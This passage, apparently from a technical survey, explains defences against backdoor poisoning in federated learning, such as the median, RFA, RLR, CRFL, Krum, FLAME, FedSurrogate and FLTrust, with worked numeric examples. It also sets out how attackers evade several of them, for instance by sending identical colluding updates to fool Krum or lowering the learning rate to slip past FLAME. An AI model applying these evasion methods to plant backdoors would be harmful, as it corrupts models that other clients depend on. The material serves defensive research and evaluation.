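Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and a malicious client sends either −10 or 0.7. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and the highest value.

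| Malicious value | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| −10 | −1.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the attacker sends −10, both robust rules do much better than the mean, which changes sign. They hardly help when the attacker sends 0.7, which lowers their results by 0.05 and the mean by 0.07. No rule that uses only these five numbers can distinguish an attacker's 0.7 from the same value sent by an honest client with slightly different data.

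The attacker can send such a value every round. If the honest values stayed the same, a shortfall of 0.05 would add up to 1.0 over 20 rounds, about as much as honest clients contribute in one round. In practice, honest clients would correct a parameter that mattered for their own data, so the attacker does better to target parameters that honest clients rarely change, as Neurotoxin does.

The median withstands extreme values as long as fewer than half of the clients send them, while the trimmed mean withstands up to $b$ extreme values at each end. If a second malicious client joined the example and also sent −10, trimming would remove only one of the two values, and the trimmed mean would fall to −1.75, while the median would be 0.95.

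Ozdayi and colleagues point out that such rules were mainly meant to stop attacks that prevent a model from learning, rather than backdoors. In their tests with the median, the plus-sign backdoor still had a success rate of 100% on the clothing images and 82.3% on the digits. Dao and colleagues later found that the median and trimmed mean work better against one enlarged update than against repeated updates of ordinary size.

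Modality affects these two rules through the number of clients that change a given parameter. Suppose three of ten clients training a text classifier have texts that contain a certain word. The other seven send zeros for the word's embedding, so the median is zero whatever the three send. This keeps a lone attacker from altering the embedding, but it also keeps the model from learning the word. Image networks have less of this problem because their filters process every image. The median can still reduce accuracy on images when clients differ. On characters divided by writer, Dao and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 54.1% with the median, against 74.8% with FedAvg.

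### The geometric median

RFA, short for robust federated aggregation, considers each client's model as a whole. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, set the next shared model to the point with the smallest total distance to the clients' models, known as their geometric median:

$$\theta^{t+1}=\arg\min_{z}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,\lVert z-\theta_i^t\rVert_2 ,$$

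where $\alpha_i$ is client $i$'s weight. No formula gives this point directly, so the server starts from a guess $v$ and improves it with repeated weighted averages:

$$v\leftarrow\frac{\sum_i\beta_i\theta_i^t}{\sum_i\beta_i},\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{\max(\epsilon,\lVert v-\theta_i^t\rVert_2)} .$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A client whose model is at distance 10 gets a tenth of the weight of one at distance 1. Three repetitions are common, and *FedSECA* (2024), a paper on another aggregation rule, used three when it tested RFA.

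The geometric median stays bounded as long as malicious clients hold less than half of the total weight. If their share is $\rho$, the exact geometric median $\hat z$ satisfies

$$\lVert\hat z-z\rVert\le\frac{2(1-\rho)}{1-2\rho}\,\max_{i\text{ honest}}\lVert\theta_i^t-z\rVert$$

for any reference point $z$, such as the model the honest clients would ideally reach together. With 10% malicious clients, the result can lie up to 2.25 times as far from that model as the furthest honest client does. With 40%, the factor is 6. The guarantee therefore becomes weaker as honest clients differ more, and a backdoored model may well fit inside the permitted region.

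RFA is also compatible with secure aggregation. The server sends out its current guess, each client calculates its own weight, and the server learns only the weighted average. Repeating this three times triples the communication. However, a malicious client can report a false weight. Pillutla and colleagues exclude this from their threat model and note that no method of this kind can withstand clients that cheat during aggregation, but an attacker with full control of a client can do so. The server can avoid the problem by calculating the distances itself, but it must then see the individual models.

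Pillutla and colleagues tested RFA on vision and language tasks with several kinds of model. It did better than FedAvg when many updates were corrupted and about as well when few were. They considered corruption from any cause, including faulty hardware, so these results provide little evidence about backdoors that leave clean accuracy intact.

The distance between honest clients' models should be checked for each modality. In a next-word predictor whose parameters are mostly word embeddings, the distance between two clients' models may largely reflect the words the clients use. RFA could then give little weight to the model of an honest person with an unusual vocabulary.

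### Reversing the step where clients disagree

The robust learning rate (RLR), the defence that Ozdayi and colleagues proposed, uses the signs of the updates. They reasoned that a backdoor requires at least some parameters to move in a direction that honest clients don't support. For each parameter, the server adds up the signs of the clients' updates and compares the total with a threshold $\tau$:

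$$\eta_j=\begin{cases}\ \ \eta & \text{if }\left|\sum_{i=1}^{K}\operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{i,j}^t)\right|\ge\tau,\\ -\eta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It then applies the ordinary average with $\eta_j$ as the learning rate for parameter $j$. Where too few clients agree, the parameter moves in the opposite direction to the average.

For example, suppose there are ten clients and $\tau=4$. On one parameter, nine honest clients send positive values and the attacker sends a negative one. The signs add up to 8, which is above $\tau$, so the server takes the usual step. On another parameter, five honest clients send +0.01, four send −0.01 and the attacker sends −0.20. The average is −0.019, almost entirely because of the attacker. But the signs add up to 0, which is below $\tau$, so the server moves the parameter by +0.019, away from the backdoor.

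When the backdoor trigger was a plus sign, the robust learning rate (RLR) defence reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% on both the clothing images and the digits. Clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point on clothing and by about three points on digits, where the clients' data differed. On CIFAR-10, RLR lowered the ASR from 88.6% to 9.0%, close to the 6.6% measured without an attack.

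The RLR threshold has to exceed the number of malicious clients in the round, which the server doesn't know, and a higher threshold reverses more of what honest clients have learned. When 40% of clients were malicious and Ozdayi and colleagues raised the threshold to match, clean accuracy on clothing was 82.5%, compared with 92.7% under plain averaging. They also tried switching RLR on late in training to remove an existing backdoor. On digits, the ASR fell to 2% and then climbed back to 45% with a threshold of 7, but ended at 1.4% with a threshold of 8.

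Later work found attacks that RLR misses and larger losses of accuracy. Fang and Chen combine their optimised trigger with a direct change to the model. They flip the signs of about 1% of the parameters in each layer, choosing those that matter least for clean accuracy. Changing so few parameters barely affects the vote, and RLR reversed about as many parameters as it would have without the attack. On characters divided by writer, Dao and colleagues found that RLR reduced clean accuracy from 74.8% to 27.9% even with no attacker present.

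RLR handles rarely used parameters worse than the median does. If three of ten clients use a word and all three move its embedding in the same direction, the signs add up to only 3. With a threshold of 4, the server moves the embedding in the opposite direction every time this happens, whereas the median would leave it unchanged. This follows from RLR's formula. The number of clients that change each parameter is therefore the first thing to check before using RLR on text.

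### Certified robustness

An attack designed for one of these rules may defeat it, and several have. A certificate, by contrast, proves that no attack within stated limits can change a given prediction. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first framework for certifying predictions against backdoors in ordinary federated training.

CRFL limits the model rather than the updates. After averaging, the server shrinks the parameter vector to a length of at most $\rho_t$ and adds Gaussian noise before sending it out. After the last round, it makes many noisy copies of the final model (1,000 in the experiments) and has them vote on each test input. A parameter change that is small compared with the noise is unlikely to alter a clear vote, so the proof has to show that the attack changes the parameters only by that little.

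The certificate gives a maximum size for the trigger, measured as the length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ of the change it makes to a training example. For one malicious client, the condition is approximately

$$\lVert\delta\rVert<\frac{\sigma}{L\,w\,\gamma\,s\,\eta_c\,r}\ \sqrt{-\tfrac12\log\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the training noise, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are cautious estimates of the vote shares of the first and second classes. In the denominator, $w$ is the client's weight in the average, $\gamma$ is the factor by which the client enlarges its update, $s$ is its number of local training steps, $\eta_c$ is its learning rate and $r$ is the poisoned share of each batch. $L$ measures how strongly a change in the input affects training. The full formula has another factor that makes the bound grow as honest training continues after the attack, but at the paper's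 settings it is so close to 1 that it makes no difference.

The bound is small. Xie and colleagues used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 20 clients and one attacker that multiplied its update by ten. For these settings, with equally weighted clients and vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1, the formula gives a bound of about 1.3. The trigger in their experiments had a length of 0.1, well within that bound. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change that turns $n$ black pixels white has a length of $\sqrt n$, so the certificate covers one such pixel but not two. A unanimous vote raises the bound to about 2, which is still too small to cover four pixels. A white $4\times4$ patch on a black background has a length of 4.

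Another test used a table of loans, with columns scaled from 0 to 1 and a trigger that raised two of them. The same calculation gives a bound of about 0.34, mainly because each client took 143 local steps instead of 30. This bound covers a shift of roughly a quarter of the range in each of the two columns. The certified size thus depends on the modality through the scale of the inputs, the amount of local training and the model's tolerance to noise.

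The certificate comes with several conditions:

- All malicious clients attack in the same single round. Xie and colleagues suggest how to extend the analysis to repeated attacks but did not test this.
- The server has to assume values for things the attacker controls. If the attacker enlarges its update by 100 instead of 10, the bound shrinks to a tenth.
- The proof requires a convex loss, meaning one without separate local minima. Neural networks don't satisfy this, and all the experiments used logistic regression.
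- The value of $L$ in the experiments accounts for the changed pixels or columns but not for the changed label.
- The guarantee is that the prediction matches that of a model trained without the attack. That prediction may itself be wrong.

CRFL can still serve as an ordinary defence for neural networks, without the proof. Fang and Chen tried this on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. A small amount of noise stopped DBA and Neurotoxin, but Fang and Chen's own attack still had an ASR of nearly 100%. More noise stopped that attack in most rounds but reduced the model's clean accuracy by almost half.

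## Defences that compare updates and discard outliers

A server that uses update filtering compares the clients' updates and leaves the suspicious ones out of the aggregation, rather than limiting every update. Filtering can remove a malicious update completely, but if the server excludes an honest client's update by mistake, it loses that client's contribution to the round.

### The steps of a filter

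Most filters go through the same five steps:

1. Choose a representation of each update. The server can use all the parameters, only the output layer, or a transformed version. FreqFed, for example, converts the parameters into frequencies and keeps the low ones.
2. Measure how far apart the updates are. Euclidean distance depends on length and direction. Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, depends only on direction.
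3. Group or score the updates, for instance by their distance to their nearest neighbours or with a clustering algorithm.
4. Discard a fixed number of updates, or everything outside the largest group.
5. Aggregate the rest, sometimes with clipping and noise.

The choices in the first two steps determine what an attacker has to imitate. If a filter uses cosine distance alone, for example, an attacker can multiply an inconspicuous update by a hundred without changing its cosine distance to any other update.

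### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum is an early filter that later work still uses as a baseline. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed it for networks in which some machines are "Byzantine", meaning that they may send anything at all. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $K$ clients are malicious and gives each update a score:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert_2^2 ,$$

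where $\mathcal N_i$ contains the $K-f-2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the whole step for that round. The method requires $K>2f+2$.

The score leaves out distant updates because two malicious clients could otherwise work together. One would send a huge update, which pulls the average of all the updates toward it. The other would send exactly that average, which the defence would select because it has the smallest total squared distance to all the updates.

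Suppose four honest clients send the updates A = (4, 4), B = (6, 4), C = (4, 7) and D = (5, 5), which average (4.75, 5), and a fifth client is malicious. With $K=5$ and $f=1$, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest other updates.

| Update | Score if the attacker sends (−20, 5) | Score if the attacker sends (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 14 | 14 |
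| D | 4 | 3 |
| Attacker | 1,157 | 2 |

When the attacker sends (−20, 5), Krum selects D, while plain averaging would give (−0.2, 5). When the attacker sends (5, 4), Krum selects this malicious update. Plain averaging would give (4.8, 4.8), which is closer to the honest average because the attacker has only a fifth of the weight.

Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so it uses more of the clients' updates than Krum does. With $m=4$, its output is exactly the average of the honest updates if the malicious update is far from them. If the malicious update is close, Multi-Krum keeps it and discards C, an honest update.

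An experiment in *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens in practice. It tested constrain-and-scale, the attack that trains an update to look normal, on CIFAR-10. The ASR was 13.9% under FedAvg and higher under Multi-Krum, at 26.8% according to the paper's table but 46.8% according to its text.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's step points, on average, in roughly the direction of the true gradient. The proof assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution and lie close together. With ten clients and $f=1$, an honest update's typical distance from the true gradient must be less than about 21% of the gradient's length. Honest updates that are almost at right angles to one another, like those in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor, don't meet this condition. The Krum paper lists biases in how data is distributed among machines,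 which are normal in federated learning, as a possible cause of Byzantine failures.

The original paper left open whether the usual version of Multi-Krum is robust, and offered a slower version that selects one update, removes it and repeats. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that the usual version is robust, using a slightly different score. They measure robustness as the worst possible squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. With ten clients and $f=1$, their formulas put this coefficient between 0.8 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with $m=9$. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that Multi-Krum is better in this case. Both guarantees weaken as clients' data becomes more varied, because the coefficient multiplies the honest variance.

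### When malicious updates resemble one another

Close neighbours lower an update's Krum score, and malicious updates can be close to one another. Suppose three of ten clients are malicious and the server correctly sets $f=3$, so each score is the sum of five squared distances. The seven honest updates have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so any two are at a squared distance of 2 and each honest score is 10.

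The three malicious clients all send the same update, which has length 1.5 and is at right angles to the honest ones. Its squared distance to each honest update is $1+1.5^2=3.25$. Each malicious update has two neighbours at squared distance zero and three at 3.25, which gives a score of 9.75, so Krum selects one of them. Without its two copies, the same update would score 16.25 and Krum would not select it.

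The three copies can't be made much longer, since at length 1.6 they would each score about 10.7. But if six of the ten clients sent the same update, each copy's five neighbours would all be other copies, and its score would be zero at any length. Krum's assumptions rule out a malicious majority, but a server that picks clients at random can't guarantee that every round satisfies them.

Dao and colleagues found that Krum failed against enlarged updates on CIFAR-10. A single-shot attack using them had an attack success rate (ASR) of 75.8%, compared with 5.1% for repeated attacks using updates of ordinary size. They attribute the failure to the enlarged updates being far from the honest ones but closer to each other. Krum did stop the single-shot attack on handwritten characters, where the ASR was 0.6%.

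FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, treats resemblance as a sign of an attack. It assumes that malicious clients share a goal and so send updates that are more alike than those of honest clients, who have different data. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds into a history $H_i$ and finds the other client with the most similar history. In simplified form, the client's weight is

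$$\alpha_i = 1-\max_{j\ne i}\cos(H_i,H_j).$$

FoolsGold gives a client less weight the more closely its updates match those of any other client. In the basic calculation, two malicious clients with a similarity of 0.98 each get a weight of 0.02, while an honest client whose closest match is 0.3 gets 0.7. The full method also reduces the penalty for honest clients that happen to resemble a malicious one, and rescales the weights so that most end up close to zero or one. FoolsGold needs no estimate of the number of malicious clients, but it can't detect a lone attacker, because no other client sends similar updates.

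In Dao and colleagues' single-shot test, the attack success rate against FoolsGold was 100% on both CIFAR-10 and handwritten characters. If the enlarged updates were similar enough to mislead Krum, FoolsGold should have given them little weight, because it down-weights updates that resemble each other. Similarity may therefore not fully explain Krum's failure.

### Directions of variation and majority clusters

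DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, looks for the direction in which the updates vary most. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed it in 2021 against attacks on accuracy. The server picks a random subset of parameters, subtracts the average update $\bar\Delta$ and finds the main direction of variation $v$, a vector of length 1. Each update then gets the score

$$s_i=\big((\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)\cdot v\big)^2 ,$$

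and the server discards the highest scores. It can repeat this with other random subsets and average only the updates that pass every time. The random subsets keep the calculation manageable for large models. The operator has to estimate the number of malicious clients in order to decide how many updates to discard.

DnC assumes that malicious updates shift far enough in a shared direction to account for most of the variation among updates. This is true in the first case of the five-client example, where the main direction is almost horizontal. The attacker at (−20, 5) scores about 392, and no honest client scores more than about 40. When the attacker sends (5, 4), the honest update C determines the main direction and has by far the highest score, so DnC discards C, as Multi-Krum does.

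FLAME, published by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues in 2022, combines a filter with the clipping and noise from the previous section. It assumes that more than half of the clients are honest and that their models point in similar directions. The server calculates the cosine distance between every pair of clients' models and groups the models with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves out isolated points. A group must contain more than half of the models, so at most one can form. FLAME discards the models outside it.

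The server then clips the remaining updates to the median length $S$ of all the updates, averages them and adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma=\lambda S$. Clipping limits enlarged updates that point in a normal direction, which cosine distance doesn't detect. The clipping bound is computed from the updates' lengths, so the operator doesn't have to set it for each dataset, but still has to choose $\lambda$.

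### The output layer and a client's history

DeepSight (Rieger and colleagues, 2022) uses the output layer to infer what kind of data a client trained on. The output layer has one set of parameters per class, and training on examples of a class changes that class's parameters most. For client $i$ and class $k$, the size of the change is

$$E_{i,k}=|\Delta b_{i,k}|+\sum_h|\Delta w_{i,k,h}| ,$$

where $\Delta b_{i,k}$ is the change in the class's bias and $\Delta w_{i,k,h}$ are the changes in its weights. If only a few classes changed much, the client's training data probably covered only a few classes. DeepSight assumes that malicious clients have such narrow data because they train on many examples of the target class.

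DeepSight removes clients by cluster, so a narrow dataset alone isn't enough to remove one. To form the clusters, the server compares the clients' output-layer changes. It also feeds random inputs to each client's model and to the shared model and compares their predictions, since clients with similar data should change the predictions in similar ways. The server discards a cluster only if enough of its members look suspicious, which protects an unusual honest client in an otherwise normal cluster. It then clips the remaining updates.

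In *FLAB*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also use the output layer, but only its biases. For each client, they find the class with the most abnormal bias and measure how far that bias lies from the median of the others. The server treats the most common class among the suspicious clients as the attacker's target and removes every update associated with it. The method assumes that all malicious clients have the same target class. It does not need most clients to be honest, and they report that it still works when more than 80% are malicious.

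FLDetector, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues proposed in 2022, compares each client with its own past. The server predicts a client's update from its previous one and from how the shared model has changed:

$$\hat\Delta_i^t=\Delta_i^{t-1}+\hat H^t(\theta^t-\theta^{t-1}) .$$

Here $\hat H^t$ estimates how updates respond to changes in the model. A client's suspicion score is the average gap between its predicted and actual updates over recent rounds. If the scores fall into two separate groups, the server removes the clients in the higher-scoring group and restarts training.

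FLDetector assumes that honest clients' updates can be predicted from their past updates, while malicious clients' updates cannot because they are crafted. This is plausible when an attacker keeps adjusting its updates to the other clients or to the defence, but a client that trains normally on a fixed poisoned dataset may be just as predictable as an honest one. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, FLDetector detected only a fifth of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10. It also needs clients that return often. If each round draws 1,000 phones from a million, a phone takes part about once every thousand rounds, and its last update is then of little use for predicting its next.

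### Why filters remove honest clients

All these methods have more difficulty detecting a backdoor when the shift it causes in an update is small relative to the normal spread of honest updates. The ratio of shift to spread is called the relative backdoor strength. Non-IID data widens the spread, which lowers the ratio even if the attack stays the same. The server can then loosen its threshold and accept more malicious updates, or keep the threshold and discard more honest ones.

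DeepSight's signal becomes ambiguous for the same reason. In digit recognition, an honest client whose data is mostly 1s and 7s would change few parts of the output layer, and so would an attacker who wants 7s classified as 1s.

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) show in *FedSurrogate* how much non-IID data can matter. They tested the same defences on an IID split of CIFAR-10 and a Dirichlet split with $\alpha=0.5$, and averaged the ASR over DBA, Neurotoxin and an attack that uses the complete trigger. From the IID to the Dirichlet split, FoolsGold's average rose from 0.5% to 25.9%, while FLAME's rose only from 0.7% to 1.8%. AlignIns, which filters updates by their directions and signs, went from 0.3% to 60.7%. Non-IID data doesn't always defeat AlignIns, though. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, its ASR stayed below 0.2% on both splits.

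The FoolsGold result is surprising because the method was designed for clients with different data and should be worse at separating attackers from honest clients on an IID split. A possible explanation is that the malicious clients also had non-IID data, which made their updates less alike.

FLAME stopped the attacks but removed many honest clients. Its false-positive rate, the share of honest clients it wrongly removed, was 31–32% on all four image datasets. The experiments had 20 clients, 16 of them honest, and FLAME must keep a group of at least 11. If it kept exactly 11, all honest, it would remove 5 of the 16 honest clients, or 31.25%. FLAME therefore seems to have kept about as few clients as it could.

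FLAME also made the model less accurate. On non-IID data, average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.3% with FLAME and 90.1% with FedAvg. On CIFAR-100, it was 56.8% with FLAME and 69.8% with FedAvg. Differences between clients can't explain most of the CIFAR-100 loss, because FLAME also lost 11.5 points on the IID version. The noise and the smaller number of contributors may explain it.

Multi-Krum similarly lowers clean accuracy in decentralised learning. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Your Neighbors Know* with 16 nodes, two of them malicious, where each node compared its own model with those of its three neighbours. On Tiny-ImageNet, Multi-Krum kept the ASR at 0%, but clean accuracy was 37.3%, compared with 48.2% for an ideal defence that removed only the malicious nodes. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 15.1% with $\alpha=0.5$ and 17.8% with $\alpha=0.25$, a difference smaller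 than the variation between runs. With only four models to compare, Krum's condition $K>2f+2$ allows no malicious node, so the original guarantee didn't apply.

False positives matter more when attackers are rare. Shejwalkar and colleagues' lower estimate of the malicious share is 0.01%. At that share, a filter with a 32% false-positive rate would remove about 3,200 honest updates for every malicious one it could catch, and a filter with a 1% rate would still remove about 100. Such filters most often remove honest updates from people with unusual data, so the model learns least from them.

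### FedSurrogate

FedSurrogate reduces these losses by checking suspicious clients a second time and keeping part of what they send. Abacha and colleagues observed that a backdoor often affects only a few layers. The server therefore calculates the average cosine distance between clients' updates for each layer, then clusters the clients using only the five layers where this distance is largest. The largest cluster becomes the trusted group.

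The second stage uses another set of layers, fixed in advance for each network. The server scores how each client's model deviates from the average model relative to the average update, and combines these scores over rounds so that one unusual round matters less. Trusted clients with outlying scores become suspects, and some suspects return to the trusted group. The paper is inconsistent about which scores indicate honesty. In the text, high scores do, but in the algorithm, suspects with low scores return to the trusted group. The server also weights the averages by dataset size, which a malicious client could overstate.

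In the last stage, the server replaces each remaining suspect's five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client. The suspect's other layers stay in the average with a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for rescued clients and 1 for trusted ones. An honest client that the filter misjudges therefore still contributes to the average.

The tests covered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with $\alpha=0.5$. All 20 clients took part in each of 100 rounds, and four were malicious. Average results on the two harder datasets were as follows.

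| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.1% | 81.9% | 69.8% | 76.6% |
| FoolsGold | 86.3% | 25.9% | 66.4% | 3.6% |
| FLAME | 83.3% | 1.8% | 56.8% | 0.3% |
| FedSurrogate | 87.7% | 1.8% | 66.7% | 0.2% |

FedSurrogate blocked the attacks as well as FLAME did and removed far fewer honest clients. Its false-positive rate was 1.1–1.2% on the two simpler datasets and 2.3–9.1% on the CIFAR datasets. Abacha and colleagues also tested it against three stronger attacks, two of which they designed with knowledge of the defence. The ASR stayed below 2.6%, but an attack that poisoned only the layers most important to the backdoor raised the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%.

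Malicious clients also made five passes over their data in each round while honest clients made only two, which could have made the malicious updates easier to recognise. The defence also depends heavily on its rescue threshold. In a test on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the false-positive rate from 24.7% to 3.7%, and 0.4 was chosen from that test. The defence assumes an honest majority, but it weakens before malicious clients reach half of the total. The ASR was below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, 15.3% with 40% and 74.9% with 45%.

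### FAROS

Hu and colleagues designed FAROS mainly to make the filter's settings less rigid. It extends Scope, an earlier filter that exaggerates the differences between updates before clustering them. After normalising the updates, the server raises the size of each entry to a power $\varphi$ and keeps its sign. With $\varphi=2$, entries of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger is nine times the smaller instead of three times.

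Scope uses a fixed power, which can make an honest client with unusual data look malicious. FAROS chooses the power in each round from $D_t$, the variance of the updates' cosine distances to their average:

$$\varphi_t=1+(\varphi_{\max}-1)\,e^{-\kappa D_t} .$$

When the updates are similar, the power is close to $\varphi_{\max}$ and brings out small differences. When they vary widely, it approaches 1 and leaves them almost unchanged. This assumes that low variation is a sign of a well-hidden attack, but updates can also vary little in a round without an attack.

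FAROS also changes how the filter picks its reference point. Scope starts from a single update, which may be a poor choice. FAROS takes the group of clients with the smallest total cosine distance to all the others, averages their updates and keeps the $m$ clients closest to that average. Several similar malicious updates could still influence which clients are in this group.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and the digits from EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 200 clients, 20 per round and $\alpha=0.4$. In the main results table, FAROS kept the ASR between 0.5% and 3.8% against model replacement, constrain-and-scale and an edge-case attack with a limit on update size. Clean accuracy stayed within 2.3 percentage points of FedAvg's in every case.

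The size of FAROS's improvement over Scope is less certain. For the edge-case attack on digits, the table gives an ASR of 3.8% for FAROS and 16.1% for Scope, while the text gives 5.8% and 6.1%. Against the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, each of FAROS's two components did worse than Scope when used alone, but the two together did better.

Hu and colleagues report no false-positive rates, so their results don't show whether FAROS keeps more of the honest clients. The operator sets $m$ in advance, and the server discards $20-m$ clients in every round, even when all are honest. FedSurrogate and FAROS were also tested against different attacks on different networks, so their ASRs don't show which is better.

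### Secure aggregation

All of these filters require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. In the usual protocol, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for each parameter. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel when the updates are summed.

Suppose clients A, B and C have the values 2, 5 and −1. A and B agree on 7, A and C on −4, and B and C on 10. A sends $2+7-4=5$, B sends $5-7+10=8$ and C sends $-1+4-10=-7$. The server adds these and gets the correct total, 6, but it can't tell from the separate numbers what each client had. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, which makes each masked value look completely random.

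When clients mask their updates, the distances between them are meaningless, so the server can't calculate a Krum score or cluster the updates. It can't clip them either, because an update multiplied by a hundred looks like any other once it is masked.

Cryptographic versions of the checks can avoid this problem because they reveal only the result of a calculation. The simplest check one client at a time. In RoFL, a system from 2021, each client proves that its update is within a size limit without revealing the update. This lets the server enforce clipping bounds, but it doesn't compare clients' updates.

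*ByzSecAgg* (2023) supports filters such as Krum by splitting each update into secret shares and distributing them among the clients. A small group of clients learns nothing from the shares it holds, but the clients can use the shares to calculate the distances between updates. The server uses these distances to select updates, and the clients then help it recover the sum of the selected ones. Each client also sends a short cryptographic commitment to its update, so it can't hand out inconsistent shares. The server should select several updates, as in Multi-Krum, because plain Krum selects only one and would reveal it.

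FLAME has a private version that divides the work between two servers. Neither server can read the updates alone, but they can if they cooperate.

These protocols require more computation than ordinary secure aggregation. Ten clients have 45 pairwise distances and a hundred have 4,950, each computed over every parameter in the model. The distances also reveal which clients have similar updates, and perhaps similar data. Encryption doesn't make the filter better at recognising attacks, so Krum would still select the malicious update (5, 4) in the five-client example. DeepSight would be much harder to run under encryption, because the servers would have to evaluate every client's encrypted model on a large set of random inputs.

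## Defences that need clean data or a reconstructed trigger

Filters compare updates with one another, so an attacker can escape them by making its update look ordinary. Li and Dai (2024), in *BackdoorIndicator*, did this by changing only the malicious client's learning rate. They trained on a strongly non-IID split of CIFAR-10, with ten clients per round, and used FLAME as the defence. At a learning rate of 0.055, FLAME caught every malicious update and the ASR was 13%. At 0.025, it caught 1.6% of them and the ASR was 88.1%, compared with 78.3% without any defence. FLAME made the attack stronger because it discarded 44% of the honest updates, which gave the malicious one a larger share of the average.

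Another group of defences examines what a model has learned about inputs, which requires either those inputs or a second model already trained on similar ones. These defences are therefore tied much more closely to one kind of data than defences that use a median or a distance between updates.

### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean dataset, which they call the root dataset. In each round the server trains on it just as a client would and obtains its own update, $\Delta_0$. Each client then gets a trust score, which is the cosine similarity between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

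$$TS_i=\max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_0)\big).$$

The server rescales every update to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score:

$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\frac{\eta}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_{i=1}^{K}TS_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i .$$

Suppose the server's update is (3, 4), which has length 5, and three clients take part.

| Client | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
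|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| Honest B | (0, 2) | 0.80 | (0, 5) |
| Attacker | (50, 0) | 0.60 | (5, 0) |

With $\eta=1$, the shared model moves by (2.9, 2.9), whereas plain averaging would move it by (18, 1.7). The attacker's update of (50, 0) still gets a quarter of the total weight because it points partly in the same direction as the server's update. An update of (−50, 0) would have scored zero. A client planting a backdoor usually trains on ordinary examples too, so its update is likely to point partly in the server's direction.

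FLTrust doesn't compare clients with each other, so it doesn't need most of them to be honest. On handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues found that the ASR stayed close to zero with up to 95% malicious clients. A root dataset of 100 examples was enough for this defence, although a model trained on those examples alone misclassified 21% of test digits, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

The main FLTrust tests covered five image datasets and one set of phone-sensor readings, with 20% malicious clients that enlarged their updates. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% with FedAvg, 96% with the median and 2% with FLTrust. For the sensor data, collected from 30 people, a simple linear model classified activities such as walking from 561 features, and the trigger set every twentieth feature to zero. FLTrust reduced the ASR on this data from 81% to 1%, which is early evidence that it can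 work outside images.

These tests favoured FLTrust because its rescaling is the natural remedy for enlarged updates. In *FLIP*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022) tested FLTrust with four malicious clients among the ten in a round. It held the ASR on CIFAR-10 to 2.2% when each attacker took part only once, but the ASR was 68.7% when attackers took part in every round. Cao and colleagues designed an adaptive attack against FLTrust, but they designed it to lower accuracy rather than plant a backdoor.

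The root dataset also has to resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the root data from a single class. On CIFAR-10, the error rate without an attack was 18% with balanced root data, 21% when one class made up 60% of it, and 90% when that class made up 80%. The ASR at 80% was 0%, but only because the model had become useless. The sensor model's error rate was only 7% at the same imbalance.

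To use FLTrust on text or audio, an operator only has to replace the root dataset. Cao and colleagues point out that Google had employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset for next-word prediction. For speech, staff could record the keywords, though a hundred recordings would cover few voices and microphones.

Word embeddings make the score harder to interpret. A hundred sentences contain only a small part of a 50,000-word vocabulary, so the server's update leaves most word embeddings unchanged. When an honest client trains on other words, the changes to their embeddings lengthen its update without increasing its dot product with the server's, so the cosine falls. If these changes account for half of the update's squared length, the trust score can't exceed 0.71, even if the rest of the update points in the same direction as the server's.

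### BackdoorIndicator

Li and Dai's own defence uses data chosen to be unlike the clients' data. The server trains the shared model to do a harmless task on this out-of-distribution data, sends the model to the clients, and checks which clients return models that still perform the task.

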